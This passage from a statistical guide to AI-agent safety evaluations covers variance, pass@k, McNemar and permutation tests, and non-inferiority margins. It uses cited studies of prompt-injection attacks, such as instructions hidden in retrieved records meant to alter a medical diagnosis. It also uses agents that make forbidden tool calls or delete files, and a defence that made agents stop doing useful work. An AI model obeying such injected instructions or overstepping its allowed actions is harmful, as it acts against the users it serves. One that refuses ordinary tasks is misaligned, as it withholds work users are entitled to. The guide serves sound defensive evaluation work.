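|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 8.6 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 8.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 |

Repeating each task can divide the variance by at most $1 + W/B$, which is 1.5 here and would make the interval 18% narrower. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this ceiling for 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little random variation to average out. The models gave single answers at a low randomness setting, so the ceiling may be different for agents that work through many steps.

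The available figures for within-task variation differ between agents. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run, 35 in some runs and 83 in none. Within-task variation made up 34% of the total variance, close to the third assumed for the invented team. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate a computer, the model Astra at low effort varied less from run to run. Over five runs of 50 tasks, it earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on 2 and never on 6. Within-task variation was about 7% of the total variance, so running each task five times instead of once lowers the standard error only from 4.7 points to 4.6.

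An evaluator needs at least two runs per task to estimate the split. With $\hat p_i$ as the measured rate on task $i$, Zhou, Wen and colleagues use

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{k}{k-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i) \qquad \hat B = s^2 - \frac{\hat W}{k}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the measured task rates. The subtraction removes the part of $s^2$ that comes from luck in the individual runs. Two or three runs per task were enough for a usable estimate on their problems.

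### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest of these studies of agents' run-to-run variation. It uses 60,000 trajectories (complete records of runs) on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check each fix. The study covers every combination of three open-weight models, two *scaffolds* and two *temperatures*, which makes 12 configurations. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. Each configuration ran for ten sweeps, where a sweep is one run of every task.

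The best and worst scores from ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A developer who ran only one sweep could have reported anything from the worst score to the best. The table gives mean pass rates, with standard deviations between sweeps in brackets, in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
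| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature 0 did not make the results repeatable. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. The standard deviations at temperature 0 were never lower than at the recommended setting and were sometimes higher. Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance.

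A single different token can change the rest of a run, because the model bases every later step on the text so far. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token when using the recommended temperature and at the 56th when using temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a class in the Django web framework worked, and the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this by comparing tasks of different lengths.

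Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of repeats needed, even where it does reduce the randomness. It changes the agent under test, and DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. Miller also objects that it can leave the total variance of a single run unchanged while making repeats unable to reduce it. In the earlier example of chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, now with true/false questions, temperature 0 turns each chance above one half into 1 and each chance below it into 0. $W$ falls from 1/6 to 0, but $B$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

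Run-to-run variation also depends on the model. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work on changing web applications, reports three full repeats for several closed models. The standard deviation of the score across repeats was about six times as large for Claude Opus 4.8 as for Claude Fable 5, so an evaluator can't use one agent's run-to-run variation as an estimate of another's.

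### What nine runs per task can detect

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 9 sweeps per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Both figures follow from the standard deviation between sweeps, $\sigma$. The average of $k$ sweeps has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and the difference between two agents' averages has one of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For significance at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of evaluations, the true difference $\Delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

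$$\Delta \ge (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 sweeps per agent (8.8 before rounding up), and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36 (35.3 before rounding up). On 500 tasks, 36 sweeps for each of two agents is 36,000 runs. The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known. A t-test that estimates $\sigma$ from the same sweeps needs about one more sweep per agent.

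These numbers measure whether one agent beats another *on these 500 tasks*. All sweeps use the same tasks, so $\sigma$ includes only the within-task variance, $\sigma^2 = W/n$, and not the differences between tasks. With enough sweeps, any real difference on these tasks becomes statistically significant, however small.

Suppose that agent A always solves 30 tasks that agent B always fails, B always solves 20 that A always fails, and both always get the same result as each other on the other 450. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points, and rerunning the tasks won't change that. But if the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger population, B might have led on another sample. The standard error of A's lead is then 1.4 points, and its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. Only more tasks can narrow this interval.

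The same distinction applies to a single score. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym has a pass rate of 34.4% and a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, which implies that $W$ and $B$ are both about 0.11. After ten sweeps, the average has a standard error of 0.5 points for these 500 tasks and 1.6 points for new tasks of the same kind. An error bar based on repeated sweeps alone shows the smaller number. *EvoWeb* correctly notes that its standard deviations leave out the variation from choosing its 32 applications.

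### One success in k runs, or k successes

Repeated runs also allow measures that a single run can't provide. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an evaluator runs each task $m$ times, with $m \ge k$, and counts $c_i$ successes on task $i$, the standard estimators start from two fractions for each task:

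$$F_i = \binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad S_i = \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

$F_i$ estimates the chance that $k$ runs of the task all fail, and $S_i$ the chance that they all succeed. Both are calculated as fractions of the ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs. Pass@k is one minus the average of $F_i$ over the tasks, and pass^k is the average of $S_i$. For a task with 7 successes in 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Only one choice contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 choices all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 29%. Cubing the measured 70% would give 34%, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky result raises the cube more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. With $k=1$, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

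An agent's pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts, can be far higher than its pass^k, the share it solves every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for the DeepSWE agent whose ordinary pass rate was 34.4%. If the agent had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, the two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because tasks differ in difficulty.

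Pass@k describes what a user gets only if something, such as a good test suite for code, can reliably pick out the successful run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to choose among their own attempts at search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by roughly half on average, but the agents often failed to recognize the correct attempt, and the success rate of their final answers was well below pass@k.

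For safety, pass@k is usually the wrong measure, since a later safe run doesn't restore the files that an earlier one deleted. If "success" means a safe run, pass^k is the probability that all $k$ runs are safe. One minus that is the probability of at least one unsafe run. For a task with an unsafe rate of $x$, this equals

$$1-(1-x)^k$$

An evaluator can estimate the probability of at least one unsafe run in $k$ runs, averaged over the suite, by replacing $c_i$ in the pass@k formula with the number of unsafe runs. For the invented agent without the confirmation rule, five runs of a random task have a 43% chance of including at least one unsafe run and a 57% chance of all being safe. Pass@5 would count a task as safe if any of the five runs was safe, so it would be 83%.

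The answer also depends on whether the $k$ runs repeat one task or cover $k$ different ones:

| Runs | One random task, repeated | A different random task each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 37% | 51% |
| 5 | 43% | 83% |
| 10 | 44% | 97% |

Repeating a task on which the agent is always safe never causes harm, so the middle column levels off at 44%, the share of tasks on which the agent is ever unsafe. When a user brings a new job each time, each job adds a new chance of failure, so the right-hand column is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the average rate. This column can be estimated without repeating any task. Even at the 10% rate measured with the confirmation rule, the probability of at least one unsafe run in 20 different jobs is 88%.

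### Counting tasks or counting runs

Suppose an agent runs ten times on each of 20 tasks, and 60 of the 200 runs are unsafe. The correct standard error for the unsafe rate across the population of tasks is 8.6 points, which gives an interval of roughly 13% to 47%. Treating the runs as 200 independent observations gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a Wilson interval of 24% to 37%, which is far too narrow.

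Pooling understates the variance by the *design effect*, $1+(k-1)\rho$. Here $\rho = B/(B+W)$ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that lies between tasks. With $\rho = 2/3$ and ten runs per task, the design effect is 7, so the 200 runs carry as much information as about 29 tasks run once each. (Tasks made from a common template cause a similar problem.)

The pooled interval is also wrong for the fixed list of 20 tasks, where it is too wide. The only uncertainty there is $W/(nk)$, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found both errors in their data. With five runs per problem, pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set.

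For claims about new tasks, Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task first and then calculating the standard error from the task averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this to a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks with three repeats. Averaging the repeats gives one score per task and configuration, which leaves five paired differences rather than fifteen. One configuration led by 0.054 on average, but its lead on one task was 0.300. If the five tasks count equally, the remaining four together slightly favoured the other configuration. Treating the fifteen results as independent would have hidden how much the average lead depended on one task.

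When each prompt is run several times, the share of prompts that ever produce a harmful response can differ from the share of responses that are harmful. The Claude 2 model card reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. The resulting 1.2% is the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in five tries. Each flagged prompt could have had between one and five harmful responses, so the share of harmful responses was between 0.2% and 1.2%. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would assume that each flagged prompt had only one. The card mentions that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so repeats of the same prompt were clearly related.

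Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment because users receive responses. That is right for someone who asks once, but the rate per prompt better reflects the risk from an attacker who can retry. Reporting the number of harmful responses to each prompt would let readers calculate both rates.

### When repeats are worth their cost

Repeats make sense when a new task costs much more than another run. If creating a task costs $c_t$ and a run costs $c_r$, the evaluator spends $n(c_t + kc_r)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

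$$k = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

Suppose each task costs the hypothetical team \$500 of an engineer's time to create and each run costs \$10. With $W/B = 0.5$, the best number of runs per task is five. A budget of \$11,000 then buys 20 tasks with five runs each, which gives a standard error of 8.8 points. The standard error would be 10.0 points for 21 tasks with one run each and 9.0 points for 18 tasks with ten runs each, so the number of runs doesn't have to be exactly five. If a program could generate tasks for \$10 each, one run per task would be best.

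Repeats can help more when an evaluator compares two similar agents. Both find largely the same tasks hard, so differences in task difficulty cancel in a task-by-task comparison, leaving mostly random variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and usually found more variation from the runs than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, averaging over repeats lowered the difference needed for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Wang's data cover only correct and incorrect answers, and safety rules may behave differently. If a confirmation rule prevents every unsafe deletion but does nothing on other tasks, its effect varies sharply between tasks, and repeats can't reduce that variation.

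Repeated runs are also useful when an agent's results are unstable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 sweeps of one configuration over the same 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If task results were independent, with the same average score of 69.4%, the expected standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, reached only if every task had the same chance of success. The excess could be due to chance, or something may have raised or lowered scores across whole sweeps. The judge also added randomness by writing new scoring criteria for each task every time. One sweep of such a benchmark is too unreliable to rank agents that score within a few points of each other.

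Finally, a team may need to know *which* tasks are dangerous. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeats of an agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen to expose such variation, gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases. A single sweep would have recorded each of the 16 as either a pass or a failure. Estimating the rate of unsafe runs on one task takes many more repeats. If all ten runs of a task are safe, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is still 26%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs of a single coding task for each pairing under test. If all 52 runs of a task were safe, the bound would be 5.6%, but only for that task.

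## Testing whether a safety change reduced unsafe actions

The hypothetical team counted 6 unsafe runs in 20 without the confirmation rule and 2 in 20 with it. To test whether the rule helped, the team needs to estimate how often a gap this large would appear if the rule had no effect. It can compare the two totals or, because both agents attempted the same 20 tasks, compare the results task by task.

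### Comparing the two totals

*Fisher's exact test* treats the 40 runs as two separate groups. Eight of the 40 were unsafe. If the rule has no effect, those eight could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs, and every arrangement is equally likely. The probability that exactly $k$ of them fall in the group without the rule is

$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{8-k}\Big/\binom{40}{8}$$

This gives 9.6% for six, 2.0% for seven and 0.2% for eight, which add up to 11.8% for six or more. The rule could also have made the agent worse, so a two-sided test adds the probability of equally large gaps in the other direction. The p-value is then 0.24, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the rule had no effect. Fisher's test is rather conservative on small samples, but even a simple z-test, which is less conservative, gives 0.11.

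The p-value does not show how large the gain might be. *Newcombe's interval* does, and it needs only the two Wilson intervals. Let $\hat p_1$ be the measured rate without the rule, with Wilson interval $l_1$ to $u_1$, and $\hat p_2$ the rate with it, with interval $l_2$ to $u_2$. The ends of the interval for the safety gain are

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) - \sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad (\hat p_1-\hat p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}$$

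The interval for the team's 20-point gain runs from −5 to 43 points, so the rule may have made the agent slightly worse or prevented most of its unsafe runs.

Checking whether the two separate 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test. If both rates have the same standard error, $s$, the intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are $1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s$ apart. But because variances add, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the difference is significant once it reaches $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s = 2.77s$. Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a significant difference, but some that overlap do too.

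### Comparing task by task

Suppose the team now looks at which tasks changed:

| | Safe with the rule | Unsafe with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without the rule | 5 | 1 |
| Safe without the rule | 13 | 1 |

On 14 tasks both agents had the same outcome, and these tasks give no information about which agent is safer. The other six are *discordant tasks*. The rule made five of them safe and one unsafe. If it has no effect, a discordant task is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The *exact McNemar test* asks how often six tosses would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly. With $b$ tasks made safe, $c$ made unsafe and $m=b+c$, the two-sided p-value is

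$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{m}{i}\Big/2^m$$

(capped at 1). For 5 and 1 it is $2\times(1+6)/64$, or 0.22.

If all $m$ discordant tasks change in the same direction, the p-value is $2/2^m$, which is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six. The test therefore can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant tasks, however large the suite is.

| Discordant tasks | Most that may go the other way for p < 0.05 |
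|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | no result is significant |
| 6 to 8 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | 1 |
| 12 to 14 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 |

The team's result could not have been significant, whichever tasks the unsafe runs came from. There were six unsafe runs without the rule and two with it, so the tasks that became safe and those that became unsafe could only have split 4 to 0, 5 to 1 or 6 to 2. The p-values for these splits are 0.13, 0.22 and 0.29. With six unsafe runs before the rule was added, the result could have been significant only if the rule had made all six tasks safe and no other task unsafe.

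Pairing helps most when the two agents fail on the same tasks. The standard error of a paired difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 11.4 points here, against 12.2 for separate groups. The improvement is small because only one task was unsafe both times. If both of the unsafe runs with the rule had been on tasks that were already unsafe without it, the standard error would have been 8.9 points. A version of Newcombe's interval that allows for the correlation between paired outcomes runs from about −4 to 42 points, barely narrower than before.

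### A paired test on 70 attacks

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, applied this test to a larger set of tasks. A *harness* here is a layer of code and written policy around a model that can block or rewrite its tool calls. Their program searches for a harness suited to one model and one kind of work. They ran it for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three domains (files, finance and telecom). In each combination, the agent attempted 70 attack tasks once without a harness and once with it. In half of the tasks, the user asks for something harmful, and in the other half, the harmful instruction is hidden in material that the agent reads. The *attack success rate* is the share of these tasks in which the attacker achieves the goal, so it is an unsafe-action rate for tasks that contain an attack.

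The reduction was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations. Five of them show the range of results:

| Model and domain | Attack success without → with harness | Attacks stopped / newly successful | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, files | 50.0% → 11.4% | 27 / 0 | 0.00000001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, files | 78.6% → 44.3% | 26 / 2 | 0.000003 |
| Sonnet 4.6, files | 10.0% → 0.0% | 7 / 0 | 0.016 |
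| GLM-5, finance | 21.4% → 10.0% | 10 / 2 | 0.039 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2.9% → 1.4% | 1 / 0 | 1.00 |

The choice of test can change whether a result is significant. For GLM-5 on finance, the two Wilson intervals overlap (13% to 32% and 5% to 19%), and Fisher's test on the totals gives a p-value of 0.10, but the paired test on the same runs gives 0.039. Sonnet 4.6 on files also has overlapping intervals and a significant paired result.

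The two non-significant results, both for Sonnet 4.6, provide little evidence about its harnesses. Without a harness, two of 70 attacks on this model succeeded in finance and one in telecom, so only a harness that made the agent much worse could have produced a significant result. Neither comparison had more than two discordant tasks.

Li and colleagues also pooled all 15 combinations and report a p-value of about $2\times10^{-78}$. Over the 1,050 pairs, the harnesses stopped 385 attacks and let 11 new ones succeed. All five models faced the same 70 attack tasks in each domain, so the pairs come from only 210 distinct tasks. The test assumes the pairs are independent, but an attack that is easy to block for one model is probably easy to block for others.

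The effect would remain statistically significant even in the worst case, where all five models respond identically to every task and the design effect is 5. The test statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, would fall from 353 to about 71, and the p-value would still be below $10^{-15}$. How well another search would do is still uncertain, because each combination has one harness from one search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out the variation between searches.

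*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) includes the per-scenario check that this pooled result lacks. It compares two versions of a system that writes medical reports. The original had one agent with broad access to data and tools, and the redesign split the work among several agents with narrower access. Each version faced 20 attack scenarios of each type on each of five models, giving 100 pairs per type. Kearns first pooled the 100 pairs, then used the scenario as the unit and counted how many scenarios succeeded against fewer models after the redesign and how many succeeded against more.

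| Where the attacker hid the instruction | Attack success | Pooled pairs: stopped / new | p | Scenarios: fewer / more / same | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record that the system retrieves | 31% → 10% | 22 / 1 | < 0.0001 | 13 / 1 / 6 | 0.002 |
| A text field in the patient's file | 42% → 25% | 21 / 4 | 0.0009 | 10 / 2 / 8 | 0.039 |

Both p-values remain below 0.05, though the second is now only just below it. Part of the increase comes from the simpler test, which ignores *how many* models an attack stopped working against. The scenario-level p-values are still the ones to quote for a claim about new attacks.

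### Several runs per task

When an evaluator runs each task several times, a task no longer has a single outcome to enter in the two-by-two table. The team can instead calculate a difference for each task,

$$d_i = (\text{unsafe share without the rule}) - (\text{unsafe share with the rule})$$

and average these differences to get the safety gain. If the rule has no effect, swapping the labels "with" and "without" on any task would give an equally likely result. A swap reverses the sign of $d_i$. A *permutation test* of this kind, also called a sign-flip test, calculates the average for every possible pattern of signs, or for several thousand random ones on a large suite. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With one run per task, it equals the exact McNemar p-value.

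Suppose the team runs every task five times with each agent and finds the same rates as before, 30 unsafe runs in 100 without the rule and 10 in 100 with it. The number of unsafe runs stays the same on 12 tasks, falls by 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 on seven others, and rises by 1 on the last. There are 256 ways to assign a rise or a fall to the eight tasks that changed, and 8 of them give a net change of at least 20 in either direction, so the p-value is 8/256, or 0.031. The repeats helped because they showed that the rule prevents nearly all unsafe runs on several tasks. Fisher's test on the 200 runs would give a p-value below 0.001, because it would wrongly treat them as 200 independent tasks.

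The *paired bootstrap* produces a confidence interval from the same differences. It repeatedly resamples whole tasks, keeping the two agents' results on each task together, and recalculates the average difference each time. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. This method has the same weakness as the ordinary bootstrap on very small suites.

Li and colleagues use a paired bootstrap for a less demanding purpose. During the search, they test each candidate harness on 12 tasks and score it by subtracting the attack success rate from the pass rate on ordinary tasks. They discard a candidate only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its score is more than 10 points below the unprotected agent's score. This avoids further tests on clearly bad candidates, but a surviving candidate may still be no better than having no harness.

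Pairing by task is impossible when there is only one task. AISI, for example, ran two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) ten times each on one cyber range, a simulated network that the agent has to break into. One checkpoint completed the range 3 times and the other 6 times. Fisher's test is appropriate because the runs form two separate groups, and it gives a p-value of 0.37. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −12 to 60 percentage points. The doubled completion count is therefore weak evidence that the second checkpoint is better, even on this range.

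### Comparing an agent with itself

An evaluator can check a statistical test by applying it where the right answer is known. The simplest case is a *null comparison*, which compares an agent with itself. Any significant difference is then a false positive.

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran seven agents without any defence on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of 400 cases that each combine a user's task with an attack. Between runs they changed only the *hash seed*, a number that affects how Python orders certain collections. In this benchmark, the seed determines the order in which the agent sees its tools. Two runs with the same seed gave identical results.

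A McNemar test at the 5% level found a significant difference in 3 of 52 pairs of runs, close to the roughly 2.6 expected from a well-behaved test. This is weak evidence that the test is well behaved, because even if the 52 pairs were independent, 3 rejections would fit any false-positive rate from about 2% to 16%. The pairs are not independent, since they reuse 30 runs. Bounite and Iklassov conclude that the comparison neither shows that the test is faulty nor rules it out.

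Bounite and Iklassov found that, across the seven agents, the variance of the attack success rate between seeds was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. One seed sets the tool order in every case, so it can push many results in the same direction and make a test that assumes independent cases overconfident. When they gave each case its own random tool order, the ratio fell to 0.9.

Null comparisons also show how large a difference can arise without any safety change. For the agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a new seed changed the outcome of up to 17% of cases, but the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because most changes cancelled out. A defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result lowered this agent's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another, and either reduction could have come from the seed alone.

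Bounite and Iklassov then ran a new test that they had planned in advance. They ran the agent with and without the defence under each of eight new sets of tool orders. The defence lowered attack success all eight times, by 4.8 points on average. A sign-flip test on the eight differences gives a p-value of $2/2^8 = 0.008$, or 0.016 after correcting for testing two agents. The defence does have a small effect on this agent, at least on these 400 cases.

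A null comparison can't show whether a test misses real effects, since a test that never finds anything would pass it. To check for missed effects, Bounite and Iklassov planted effects of known size. They took twelve runs of an undefended agent, randomly assigned six to each side, and made the attack fail in a random set of cases on one side. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size. One test used a single run per side. The other, a *randomization test*, compared the average of the six runs on each side with the averages under all 924 ways of dividing the twelve runs into two groups of six.

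Share of repetitions in which each test reported an effect, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Planted effect (points) | McNemar, one run per side | Randomization, six runs per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Even with 400 cases, the test on single runs missed a real 3-point effect more than two thirds of the time. The results depend on the agent. For Qwen3.5-9B, which had more stable outcomes, the same test detected a 3-point effect 74.9% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because all repetitions for an agent reuse the same twelve runs.

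The randomization test does better partly because it uses six times as many runs and partly because it tests a narrower claim. Like repeated sweeps of a fixed suite, it can show that the defence changes outcomes on these 400 cases, but it can't show that the defence would change outcomes on new attacks.

### Many comparisons at once

A team that tests one useless change has a 5% chance of a false positive. If it tests 18 useless changes independently, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{18}$, or 60%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

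*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often six models attempted forbidden tool calls under three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One prompt was neutral, one stressed safety and one encouraged tool use. Comparing each pair of prompts for each model gave 18 planned tests, so the corrected significance threshold was $0.05/18 = 0.0028$. All 18 p-values were below 0.05, and 16 were below the corrected threshold. The other two came from comparing the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017).

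Those two would have passed under *Holm's method*, which gives the same protection as Bonferroni but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The thresholds for the last two p-values would be 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method needs no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

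Dependence between runs is a more serious problem here than the choice of correction. The rates for each model and system prompt come from about 756 runs, nine for each of 84 requests. The z-tests treated these runs as independent, which makes the p-values too small, and neither correction fixes this. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per request. Of the 16 surviving comparisons, 13 remained significant across 100 random selections, including all six between the neutral and the safety prompt. This is good evidence for the large effects, such as GPT-5.2's rise from 31% to 73% of runs without a forbidden call.

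The check is less informative about the three comparisons that lost significance. They had the smallest effects of the 16, and a test on 84 runs has much less power than one on 756, so they may have failed for lack of data. Averaging the nine runs of each request would keep all the data. Since every request appeared under all three system prompts, a sign-flip test on the 84 differences between these averages would also gain power from the pairing.

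Li and colleagues did not correct for running 15 tests. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, 11 of the 13 significant results remain significant, and Holm's method gives the same 11. The two that are no longer significant are Sonnet 4.6 on files and GLM-5 in finance.

Unreported comparisons also need to be counted. A team that tries ten wordings of its confirmation rule and publishes the best has made ten comparisons, and the best wording's lead is probably partly due to luck. The remedy is to choose on one set of tasks and test on another, as Li and colleagues do. In one of their experiments, a telecom harness scored 95 on the 30 tasks that guided the search but only 76 on new tasks. One of the harness's rules applied only to tools with particular names, so luck was not the only cause of the drop.

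Subgroups create the same difficulty. Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after the experiment. Attacks hidden in text fields that tried to change the reported diagnosis succeeded in 77% of trials before the redesign and 73% after it. The success rate for all attacks with other goals fell from 22% to 3%. The difference is large and important for a medical system, but Kearns rightly calls the grouping exploratory. A new set of attacks, sorted by goal in advance, would test the difference fairly.

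### Whether the agent can still do its job

A change can reduce an agent's unsafe actions by making it do less of everything, including useful work. Bounite and Iklassov found this with a defence that adds a warning to the user's task. It cut the attack success rate of an agent built on Mistral-Nemo by about 26 percentage points, but in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent made no tool calls. The same defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama-3.1-8B agent completed from 50.5% to 17.0%. Showing that a change made an agent safer therefore also requires evidence about its pass rate on ordinary tasks.

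The invented agent passed 14 of 20 tasks without the confirmation rule and 13 with it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1.0, but this does not show that the rule left performance unchanged. Newcombe's interval for the fall in the pass rate runs from −23 to 32 percentage points, so the rule could have eliminated nearly half of the agent's successes. Even if all 13 tasks passed with the rule were among the original 14, the paired interval would extend to a fall of about 16 points.

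A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the change did unacceptable damage, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject that. The steps are:

1. Before the evaluation, state a margin $\delta$, the largest fall in the pass rate that would be acceptable.
2. Calculate the 95% interval for the fall.
3. Conclude that performance was kept, within the margin, only if the upper end of the interval is below $\delta$.

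This rule accepts a harmful change at most about 2.5% of the time. Suppose the team can tolerate a fall of just under 10 points. The first row below is the team's actual result. The other two are hypothetical results on larger suites, treated as separate groups.

| Tasks | Pass rate | 95% interval for the fall (points) | Significant fall? | Within the 10-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% → 65% | −23 to 32 | no | not shown |
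| 500 | 70% → 68% | −4 to 8 | no | yes |
| 5,000 | 70% → 68% | 0.2 to 3.8 | yes | yes |

The first two rows have the same result when testing for any fall, but different results when testing whether the fall is within the margin, which is the test that matters. In the third row, the fall is real but acceptably small. The margin has to be based on what users can tolerate and chosen before seeing the interval, because a team that picks it afterwards can make almost any result pass.

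Li and colleagues ran 30 ordinary tasks in each of 15 combinations and note that the pass-rate intervals with and without a harness overlap in all of them. They correctly describe the losses as within sampling noise, but this doesn't rule out large losses. With Qwen3.7-plus on files, the pass rate fell from 86.7% to 70.0%, and Newcombe's interval for the fall runs from −4 to 36 points. The average pass rate over all combinations, which is more informative, fell by 3.3 points, with an interval of roughly −2 to 8 points if the 450 pairs were independent. That would meet a 10-point margin but not a 5-point one, and the average could hide a serious loss for a particular model.

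Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether blocking forbidden tool calls also discouraged models from attempting them. No model showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 4.5 points. They report that their design could reliably detect only effects of at least 10 to 13 points, so a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. They calculated this limit by treating repeated runs of the same request as independent, so the true limit is probably higher.

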